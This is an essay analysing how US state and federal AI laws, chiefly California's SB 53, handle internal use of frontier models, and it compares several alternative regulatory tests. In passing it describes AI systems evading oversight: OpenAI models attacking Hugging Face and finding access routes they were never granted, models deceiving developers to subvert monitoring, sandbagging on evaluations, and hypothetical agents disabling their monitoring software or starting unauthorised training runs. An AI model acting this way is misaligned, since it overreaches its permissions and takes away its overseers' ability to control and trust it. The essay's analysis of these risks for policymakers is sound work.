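The most important of these is the "frontier AI framework", a public document in which a large developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the oversight provision reflects a growing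 concern that advanced systems will evade the controls companies place on them. For the research agents, the framework requirement is much more useful than a duty to tell job applicants about an automated decision.

The company must follow the framework it has written. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The lab assistant's developer, with $2 billion in annual revenue, takes in that much about every four and a half hours. The company might worry more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules than about the fine.

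Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months by default, but a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. The word "any" gives the company some further freedom, because its own framework largely determines when it assesses this risk.

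The Office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know what they contain, and the public can't obtain them under California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly anonymised report on serious incidents, but the Act requires no similar report on internal use. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a description of how a company guards an unreleased model could help a thief. But it also prevents outside researchers from comparing different companies' summaries or noticing when one company's summaries become unusually short.

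### Which incidents a company must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature clearly expected some incidents to happen before release. There are four kinds:

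- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

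Under this list, a company doesn't have to report the theft of an unreleased model unless somebody is hurt. This is strange, because the state might be able to help prevent the injury if it knew about the theft.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger California's disclosure rules, according to a Politico account cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody died, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The fourth category might have applied if the models had also deceived OpenAI, but OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

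### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both use the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws, including the New York amendments in bill S.8828. The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

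| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
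| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Yes |

New York also requires developers to register with the state. Kwon and Casper note that this helps the state identify the developers its law covers, but not the systems they run internally. California has no such register. Illinois requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), they must also send regular summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency management agency.

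The audits are the most important change for internal models. From 2028, each large developer must have an independent auditor check its compliance every year, and Illinois has rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. An audit could reveal that a company is sending reassuring summaries to the state while ignoring its own framework, but it might not reveal that the framework itself is too weak.

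The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, broadly favours the shared design. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing a list of required tests into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving the numbers in the definitions alone, since they can become outdated just as quickly.

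### The lab assistant falls below the threshold

The lab assistant's training took 6 × 10^25 operations, 60% of the threshold. If it is the largest model its developer has trained or started to train, SB 53 doesn't cover the company, despite its $2 billion in revenue. The thousand research agents are copies of the same model, so the Act doesn't cover them either. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois.

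If the company also sold a chatbot that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, it would be a large frontier developer. But the duties on internal use apply to "its frontier models", and the lab assistant still wouldn't be one. The company would have to send California summaries of the risks from using the chatbot model in-house, but could leave out the research agents.

The whistleblower protections are the one part of SB 53 that could bring the agents to the state's attention. They go further than the rest of the law because they define catastrophic risk by reference to a *foundation* model, without the compute threshold. If an employee of this company reasonably believed that the research agents posed a specific and substantial danger to the public because of such a risk, SB 53 would protect a report to the attorney general. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing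 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed the problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Building a successor could also bring the company under the Act. If it plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations to train the successor, it becomes a frontier developer when the training run begins. Its internal-use duties would still cover only the successor, not the smaller agents that designed it. The state could receive an assessment of the new model and learn very little about the agents that chose its training data.

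### Fine-tuning counts towards the total

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to the model. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping the first run just below it and calling the rest of the training something else.

If the lab assistant's developer improved it in rounds of 5 × 10^24 operations, eight rounds would bring the total to exactly 10^26. A frontier model must exceed that number, so the ninth round would make the assistant one. The staff might notice nothing unusual that day, and there would be no launch for outsiders to observe. The company would need a running record of its training compute to know that its duties had begun.

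Computing operations spent on parallel versions, by contrast, are not added together. If the company made one version of the assistant for programming and another for chip design, and spent 2 × 10^25 operations on each, each would total 8 × 10^25. Neither would be a frontier model, although the company had spent 10^26 operations on the whole family.

The rule also counts only what goes into training the model. Research agents might run ten thousand small experiments to find a better training method, and the Act's wording doesn't clearly add the cost of those experiments to the successor's total. It also doesn't mention the computing power the agents use to reason, write code and analyse results. A company could spend far more on AI-run research than on the final training run, and the successor could still fall below the threshold, especially if the research made training cheaper.

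### Anthropic's statement about training compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed strong evidence that this matters in practice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Many took considerably fewer.

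*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user backslashN, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, as SB 53's figure does. The two numbers are therefore comparable, and most of the 2026 Claude models were not frontier models as California defines the term.

Kaplan's statement is about *most* of the models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is outside the Act. A single model above the threshold would make the company a large frontier developer. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to assess its smaller models or include them in the summaries for the state, even if it uses them extensively in-house.

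The disclosure also weakens a standard argument for compute thresholds, that they are easy to check. Developers can usually estimate the total before training starts, but outsiders have much more trouble because AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. A researcher relying on public estimates might have assumed for most of the year that California's law covered models that were below its threshold.

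### What a compute threshold can still do

Training compute remains useful for separating companies that could build a very capable model from the great majority that could not. A student with a laptop will never come close to 10^26 operations. But the compute needed for any given capability falls as methods improve. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a fixed threshold will miss new models that do more with less compute while still covering older, inefficient ones.

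Nesov, a commenter, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now build an equally strong model with 10^26 operations, which is exactly California's limit, so the model would fall outside the definition. If AI systems are also speeding up the search for better methods, as METR found at Anthropic, the threshold could become outdated sooner than the legislature expected.

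McCandlish favours a lower threshold. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. The EU uses the same level to presume that a general-purpose model is among the most capable. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden Anthropic's rivals.

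A limit of 10^25 would cover both the lab assistant and the research agents. California would then have to rely on the words "extensively" and "catastrophic risk" to distinguish an assistant that drafts memos from a thousand agents that run experiments. The lower limit would also become outdated, since a tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of progress if methods became three times as efficient every year.

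The main objection to lowering the limit is that it would burden small companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's criticism that a federal bill Anthropic drafted with the same limit would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks is right that more companies will exceed a fixed limit as computing gets cheaper. However, SB 53 already has a revenue test that would spare start-ups most of the work, so the objection applies much less to California's law than to one that uses compute alone.

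Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining loss would reflect a more efficient first stage, which a count of operations misses. But it wouldn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, even though the operations used in that stage count toward SB 53's total.

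The legislature expected to revise the definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the Act will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Anthropic's disclosure gives the department a strong reason to recommend a change. Only the legislature can make that change, so companies will keep using the current number until it does.

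### The lack of outside checks

Even for a model above the threshold, California relies heavily on what the company reports. Kwon and Casper object that SB 53 doesn't define "extensively" or specify which changes to an internal system require an updated disclosure between the quarterly summaries. A company could connect a model to its production systems the day after filing a summary, and the state might not learn of it for three months.

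Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists are much less help with internal models, so the state will depend mostly on employees. The Reason Foundation worries that companies will send a summary every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that nobody will learn much from it. Both criticisms could be correct, because a routine report is least informative when the recipient can't check it.

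Ziosi and colleagues (2026) interpret the Act more hopefully in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry it out. In their view, companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while public bodies verify what they say. This produces information for better laws later and avoids locking in rules that might soon be obsolete.

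SB 53 relies heavily on trust and provides for little verification. The state receives documents, and the attorney general can sue over false statements or broken commitments, but the Act doesn't create inspectors or give the Office of Emergency Services a general power to examine a model. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and assess AI, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also leave much to early decisions by officials, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. A strict interpretation of the framework duty could make a large difference without new legislation.

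### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend the Act, which it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from getting around internal controls.

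OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The July attack closely fits this definition. An incident would no longer have to cause deaths or a billion dollars of damage to count, and the word "could" might extend the definition to near misses.

The definition is still rather narrow. If the research agents broke into a hospital and deleted its appointment system without compromising confidential information, the incident might not count. It also wouldn't count if they attacked only their own developer by switching off its monitoring software or starting an unauthorised training run. And because the request concerns frontier models, a company would not have to report the same incident to the state if its model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

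Lowering the compute threshold would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable in California, because the Act would still have required one of its four kinds of critical safety incident. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, and that may be part of the reason. The threshold and the definition of an incident therefore need to change together.

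### Federal proposals and the risk to state laws

Congress could extend these duties nationwide or remove them. The effect of a federal duty on internal use would depend largely on whether the duty begins when a company releases a model or when the company starts using it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require evaluations for scheming and loss of control, which can happen before an AI system is released. However, Kwon and Casper read the bill as enforceable only after a release. The bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

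Anthropic's draft bill became public in October 2026, after the company shared it with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who said the draft translated the company's policy ideas into legislative language but didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

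These figures match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, where they determine which risks a company has to assess. In a blocking power, they would determine when the government can step in, and proving a threat of that size before anything has happened could be very hard. A power that only prevented release would also leave the company free to keep running the model as a team of research agents. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

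Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a review of the proposal for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal law would help companies and consumers only if it replaced the state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The rules do cause confusion, but less for frontier developers than the number of laws suggests, because the three states use nearly the same definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus.

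The White House has pressed for a single national standard since an executive order in December 2025. According to a Hoover Institution paper, it followed that order with a legislative framework in March 2026 and another order in June, which set up a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators. The June order does not allow the system to be interpreted as a mandatory licence. Voluntary sharing could give officials an early look at an unreleased model, but a company with something to hide could decline. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the state laws may face a federal challenge, though for now companies still have to plan for all three.

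The new Congress may be more willing to regulate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. A compromise might create some federal duties in exchange for overriding state law. If those duties began only at release, a company with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations could stop reporting on its internal use by not releasing it.

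SB 53 itself allows a less drastic outcome. California can designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own, and a company can then follow that standard instead. This replaces only the incident-reporting section, so the company would still have to manage the risks of internal use and send its summaries to the state. In Illinois, a federal substitute must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

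## Tests that depend on neither release nor effects on a person

California's law mentions internal use but does not cover the thousand research agents, because their model falls below a compute threshold. Lawmakers have other options, some with long precedents. Stix and colleagues found strict rules in chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation on how companies handle and use dangerous products before release, or regardless of it. Acharya and Delaney (2025), in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, recommend that AI companies learn from the security practices of nuclear and biological research.

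A law could cover an unreleased system because of its first use, its measured capabilities, its access rights, its role in the developer's research, or the developer's size. First use is a trigger, and the other four are scoping criteria. The table applies a simple version of each to the four test systems.

| Test | Lab assistant | Research agents | Grid controller | Hiring screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
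| First use | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Measured capability | Depends on the model's results | Same result, unless the number of copies counts | Not covered | Not covered |
| Access rights | Covered only if it can act without approval | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Function in AI research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Size of the developer | Covered if the company spends enough | Covered if the company spends enough | Not covered | Not covered |

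### First use, including the developer's own

Under a first-use test, a duty begins before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses an AI system for work other than testing it. The EU AI Act has a version of this test for systems, but it is unclear whether it covers models. A regulator could require the company to declare the date of first use and could check that date against access logs, which should show when someone outside the testing team first ran the model.

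A duty that begins when a developer first uses a model internally would have applied to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an early version available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Such a duty also looks feasible, since Anthropic already held a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model. METR made the general case for addressing risks before release in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

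Biosafety law offers the closest precedent. The EU has one directive on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms and a separate one on the contained use of modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria and viruses. The first requires a company to get consent before it plants a field trial or sells a modified seed. The second requires a laboratory to notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for this work, even if nothing is supposed to leave the building. The laboratory assesses each project and puts it in one of four risk classes. It can start further projects in the lowest class without another notification, but it needs the authority's consent for those in the top two. If it is unsure of the class, it normally has to take the stricter precautions.

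AI law could copy this arrangement, with a short notice for the lab assistant and prior consent for the research agents. But the directive relies on containment, which is a greater burden for an AI company than for a biologist. A biologist can study a bacterium in a sealed cabinet, but research agents are useful largely because they can reach code, data and other computers. A company may also retrain its agents every few days, while a bacterium stays much the same from week to week.

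A first-use test would have missed the prototype in the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had only ever run it in tests. The contained-use directive avoids this problem because it covers making and storing the organism as well as using it. An AI law that followed it closely would therefore apply from training onward. A first-use test on its own also covers far too much, including the hiring screener and a florist's delivery-planning program, so it needs another condition to narrow it.

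The most serious practical objection is that internal systems change continuously and have no clear versions. Kwon and Casper add that one assessed system can split into several variants that then develop separately. A company would have to file notices almost constantly if every change counted as a new first use, but if no change counted, a notice filed in January could cover a completely different system by summer.

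Delaney and colleagues propose a workable test that would require a new report when an internal system poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes its goals harder to check. Fixing a bug or adding a single tool wouldn't require a new report. If a change undermined the developer's safety argument, the developer would have 14 days to update that argument. A quarterly report would cover small changes that had accumulated.

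This seems about right for most companies, though the developer still judges its own changes. Oddly, because the comparison is with released systems, a company that had already released an unsafe model could use an equally unsafe one in-house without having to write a new report on it.

### Measured capability

A capability test covers a model that can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The law has to specify the task, the conditions and the pass mark. For example, it could cover any model that breaks into at least 10 of 20 test networks without human help, with its safeguards off and good tools available. An approved laboratory would run the test on networks that the developer had never seen. If the lab assistant's model passed, the law would cover it even if staff used it only for memos. A similar test for AI research could require the model to improve a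 training method by a set margin using a fixed amount of computing power.

The threshold could also rise as models improve, like the EU AI Act's standard for the most capable models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier AI laws address. A moving standard wouldn't become outdated as quickly as a count of training operations. But if it covered only the leading models, the law would stop covering a dangerous model once several companies had built better ones, even though the model was no safer than before.

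The EU's Seveso III directive, an industrial-safety law, regulates sites according to the measured hazard and quantity of the dangerous substances present. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and write an accident-prevention policy. At 25 tonnes, it must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan. These duties apply even if the chlorine is never sold and harms nobody. The operator must also add up related hazards, so a site with half the limit of each of two toxic gases is covered.

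A rule like this for AI could distinguish the research agents from the lab assistant, which a test of the model alone can't do. The hazard would be the model's capability, and the quantity would be how much the company runs the model. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computation used to run a model. If one copy working continuously would reach the limit in 1,000 days, 1,000 copies would reach it in one day. But 1,000 copies sorting invoices would reach it just as fast, though they are probably harmless.

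The comparison with chlorine is still imperfect. A company with enough computers can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes, whereas a plant needs tanks and lorries to go from 1 tonne of chlorine to 30. A model may also become much more capable when someone gives it a better tool, while a tonne of chlorine is about equally toxic everywhere. The directive addresses a similar problem by counting dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if the operator lost control of a process, as well as those already present. An AI law could likewise count the capabilities that a model would foreseeably gain from tools it could access.

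A capability test would also cover companies that use a strong model to find and repair flaws in their own software, since defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Covering them is acceptable if the resulting duty is to secure the model and report on it, but a ban would be harmful. The test would also miss danger that comes from a combination of systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass inspection separately, though together they could pose a serious risk.

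Critics also doubt that anyone can measure capability well enough. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that the best models may be nearing the limit of what two standard tests relevant to AI research can measure. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

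Lewis's point matters less for a legal test than for a forecast, because a law that needs only a pass mark can do without a perfect scale. Sandbagging is a harder problem. An examiner can check for it by retraining the model to try harder, but passing is still much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than failing is that it's safe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding them brings legal duties. They add that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, when some of the dangers may first appear. The incentive problem is real, but a law can reduce it by basing the duty to test on a company's size or spending, regardless of what the company expects to find. The model's capabilities would then determine how heavy the later duties are.

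The tests also need people to run them, and regulators have few who can. American banking agencies have long experience of checking models in banks. Even so, they excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance this year because it is new and changing fast, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

One way around the shortage is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government supervisor. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules and could appeal against its decisions to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. It could presumably pay engineers more than a ministry can, but the companies might come to control it. Small teams of government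 evaluators can also do useful work. Charnock and colleagues report that British and American government testers found several ways to bypass Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards after the companies gave them access to non-public versions.

### Access rights

A test based on access rights concerns what a system can do in its current position, whatever its skill. It could cover any AI system that can do one of the following without a person approving the particular action:

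- change or delete software, data or accounts that other people rely on
- start a training run or alter a model's weights
- change its own permissions, or the logs and software that monitor it
- send commands to physical equipment

This test covers the grid controller and the research agents, which start training runs. It doesn't cover the lab assistant if staff read its code and copy it across themselves. It would have covered Amazon's coding tool Kiro last December, once Kiro could change a live system without the usual approval.

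Companies already keep much of the evidence, because their computer systems need a record of what each account may do. Chan and colleagues include lists of AI permissions among the measures of research automation that companies could most feasibly start tracking. An inspector could compare the list with the actual settings and then try a forbidden action in a copy of the system.

An inspector would need to do this because a system may be able to reach more than its official permissions allow. An agent that can read a file containing an administrator's password has, in practice, an administrator's access. American law on dangerous pathogens addresses the same issue. Laboratories must register with the government before they possess a "select agent", such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, and the FBI vets the people who will have access to it. A person has access if they hold the pathogen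 or have the ability to gain possession of it, so a researcher with a key to the freezer has access even if they never open it.

Those rules also require a laboratory to report a theft immediately, even if no one has fallen ill. California's rule on stolen model weights requires a report only after the theft has led to an injury.

The analogy fails in one important way, because an AI agent, unlike anthrax, can search for access and may find a route its developers overlooked. OpenAI's models did this in July, so a list of their official permissions would have understated the danger. Charnock and colleagues describe an exercise in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. A law based on access rights should probably require such exercises regularly, because otherwise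 it would cover only the access a company thinks it has granted.

The definition also has to account for trivial automation. A script that deletes old backups every night changes data without approval, and so does a coding agent that cleans up its own test folder. A law could exclude conventional programs and actions confined to an isolated copy. The definition would still cover some harmless systems, which is tolerable if the law requires only a short entry in a register.

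A company might try to avoid such a test by having a person approve everything. An engineer who approves 600 actions in an eight-hour shift has an average of 48 seconds for each. The law could require evidence that people understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues suggest "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and has the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company must stop that work until someone can. Auditing every small change would be demanding, but auditors would check only a sample, which would still show whether people understand the work they approve.

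A detailed register of access rights would help a thief by showing which systems could reach the weights and which controls protect them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies put their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, separate from the material that could support a public summary. They also say companies should consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report. American pathogen law already exempts sensitive details about registered laboratories from public-records requests.

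Even if the regulator keeps the list confidential, someone could break into its computers. A sensible arrangement would keep the detailed list at the company, where inspectors could read it, and send the regulator only the categories, such as which systems can start training runs and roughly how many people can stop them. The regulator would still know enough to decide where to look, and anyone who stole its copy would learn much less.

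### Function in AI research

The research agents are a concern mainly because they help build the next model. A test based on function addresses this directly. It could cover a developer once AI systems complete more than a quarter of its AI research from general instructions, with people only supervising.

Charnock and colleagues' version depends on the kind of work a model does and sets no minimum share. They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core systems. They deliberately include models that are also on sale, because a public model can do dangerous work in-house. The lab assistant would not meet this definition while it drafted memos, but might if its code went into the training software.

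A law that uses a percentage has to specify what it is a percentage of. Suppose the research agents run 900 small experiments in a quarter while people run 100 large ones, which take 90% of the computing power. AI has then done 90% of the research by number of experiments but 10% by computing power. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because each can be misleading. Besides computing power, they suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes on equipment instead of people, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at a common list of research tasks, rating more than sixty from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them.

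The level of AI help that a test counts matters as much as the denominator. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, but Bodkin and colleagues note that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. A 50% threshold would therefore have covered Anthropic if the test counted collaboration, but not if it counted only work that AI led.

Outsiders can't calculate such figures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about it. A regulator would need legal power to get similar answers from an unwilling company.

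The same American rules on pathogens offer a precedent for regulating research by its function. A laboratory needs the government's approval before it conducts certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. It also needs approval to possess the products of those experiments. For AI, the equivalent product would be the successor model, so the need for approval would continue after the agents had finished their work.

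The list of experiments is much harder to write for AI, however. Biologists can name a trait that would make a microbe more dangerous, but much AI research consists of small improvements to speed, data and code, and a dangerous ability may emerge from many of them together. A rule requiring prior approval for all such work would cover nearly everything an AI company does. A duty to report what share of research is automated is more realistic.

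A percentage limit would also cover the wrong people if it were the only test. Two students whose agents do 95% of their research on tiny models would exceed any plausible limit. A large company that kept people in charge of 80% of its research could stay below the limit, even if agents made the few decisions that mattered most. The test would not cover the grid controller, however dangerous it may be.

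Many researchers also doubt that any percentage marks the point where automation becomes dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents were sceptical about drawing effective red lines, and one thought that the more concrete a line was, the less it had to do with the underlying danger. These doubts are a strong argument against halting research automatically at 25%, but a weaker one against a reporting duty, because a regulator can learn something useful from the figure even if it doesn't mark where the danger begins.

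Companies can legitimately object that publishing this information could expose trade secrets. A jump in the computing power going to internal models could reveal a new training run long before release, and the list of tasks could show rivals how a company organises its research. Charnock and colleagues add that publishing a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up. They recommend broad public summaries, some of them delayed, and confidential reports to regulators or trusted third parties. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish figures for the whole industry. This works badly when there are very few companies. If an average covers only two, each can use its own figure to calculate the other's.

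The contained-use directive is a reasonable model for separating secrets from facts the public should have. A laboratory can ask the authorities to protect commercially sensitive details, but it can't keep secret its location, the general characteristics of the organism, the risk class or the containment measures. Similarly, an AI company could protect its training methods while the public learned that automated research was under way and what kind of oversight it had. Regulators would still need the details, and a leak would do real harm, but banks and drug companies have long accepted this risk.

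### The developer's spending or computing capacity

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating the company. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research to develop broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest spending on computing power as an alternative measure. A covered company's duties can extend to everything it does with AI, including security, staff vetting and internal use of models.

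The main legal precedent is finance, where the requirements for many American institutions depend on their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drug companies. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI company resembles a bank in this respect, since a change in access rights can make a safe model dangerous within a day. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because a bank's assets give some indication of how much damage its failure could do, whereas an AI company could spend $2 billion on a model that turns out to be mediocre.

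Spending is relatively easy to check. A regulator can use audited accounts, payrolls, cloud bills and records of AI chip purchases, all of which companies already keep for other reasons. A test based on computing capacity could count the chips a company owns or rents. Large clusters are difficult to hide because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity.

This test covers the start-up with billions to spend and no revenue, which escapes California's duties on internal use. It also covers both the lab assistant and the research agents if their developer spends enough, and nobody has to decide whether a retrained agent is a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the company could report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in its systems. Between those reports, it could disclose any major decision likely to increase those capabilities or tendencies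 substantially. The reports would cover the company's systems however it drew the boundaries between its models.

Companies could try to split their research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Creative accounting within a single company is harder to spot. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the rules counted only the final training run and left out repeated calculations and abandoned branches. A law on research spending should count failed experiments and the cost of running research agents.

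Any fixed sum will also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those totals presumably include the cost of serving customers as well as research, but they show how fast the industry's budgets are growing. A $1 billion limit might soon cover many companies well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to revise it less often than a limit on training compute, which is plausible because legislators can understand a budget more easily than a new training method.

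The more serious weakness of a test based on the developer is that dangerous systems don't stay with large developers. The test would miss the trading firm that might spend only a few million dollars to download a published model and run it as a team of research agents, and a grid operator that buys its controller. In October, Epoch AI found that the best openly downloadable model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. It also reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need separate rules in that case, because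 new dangers are likely to appear with them first.

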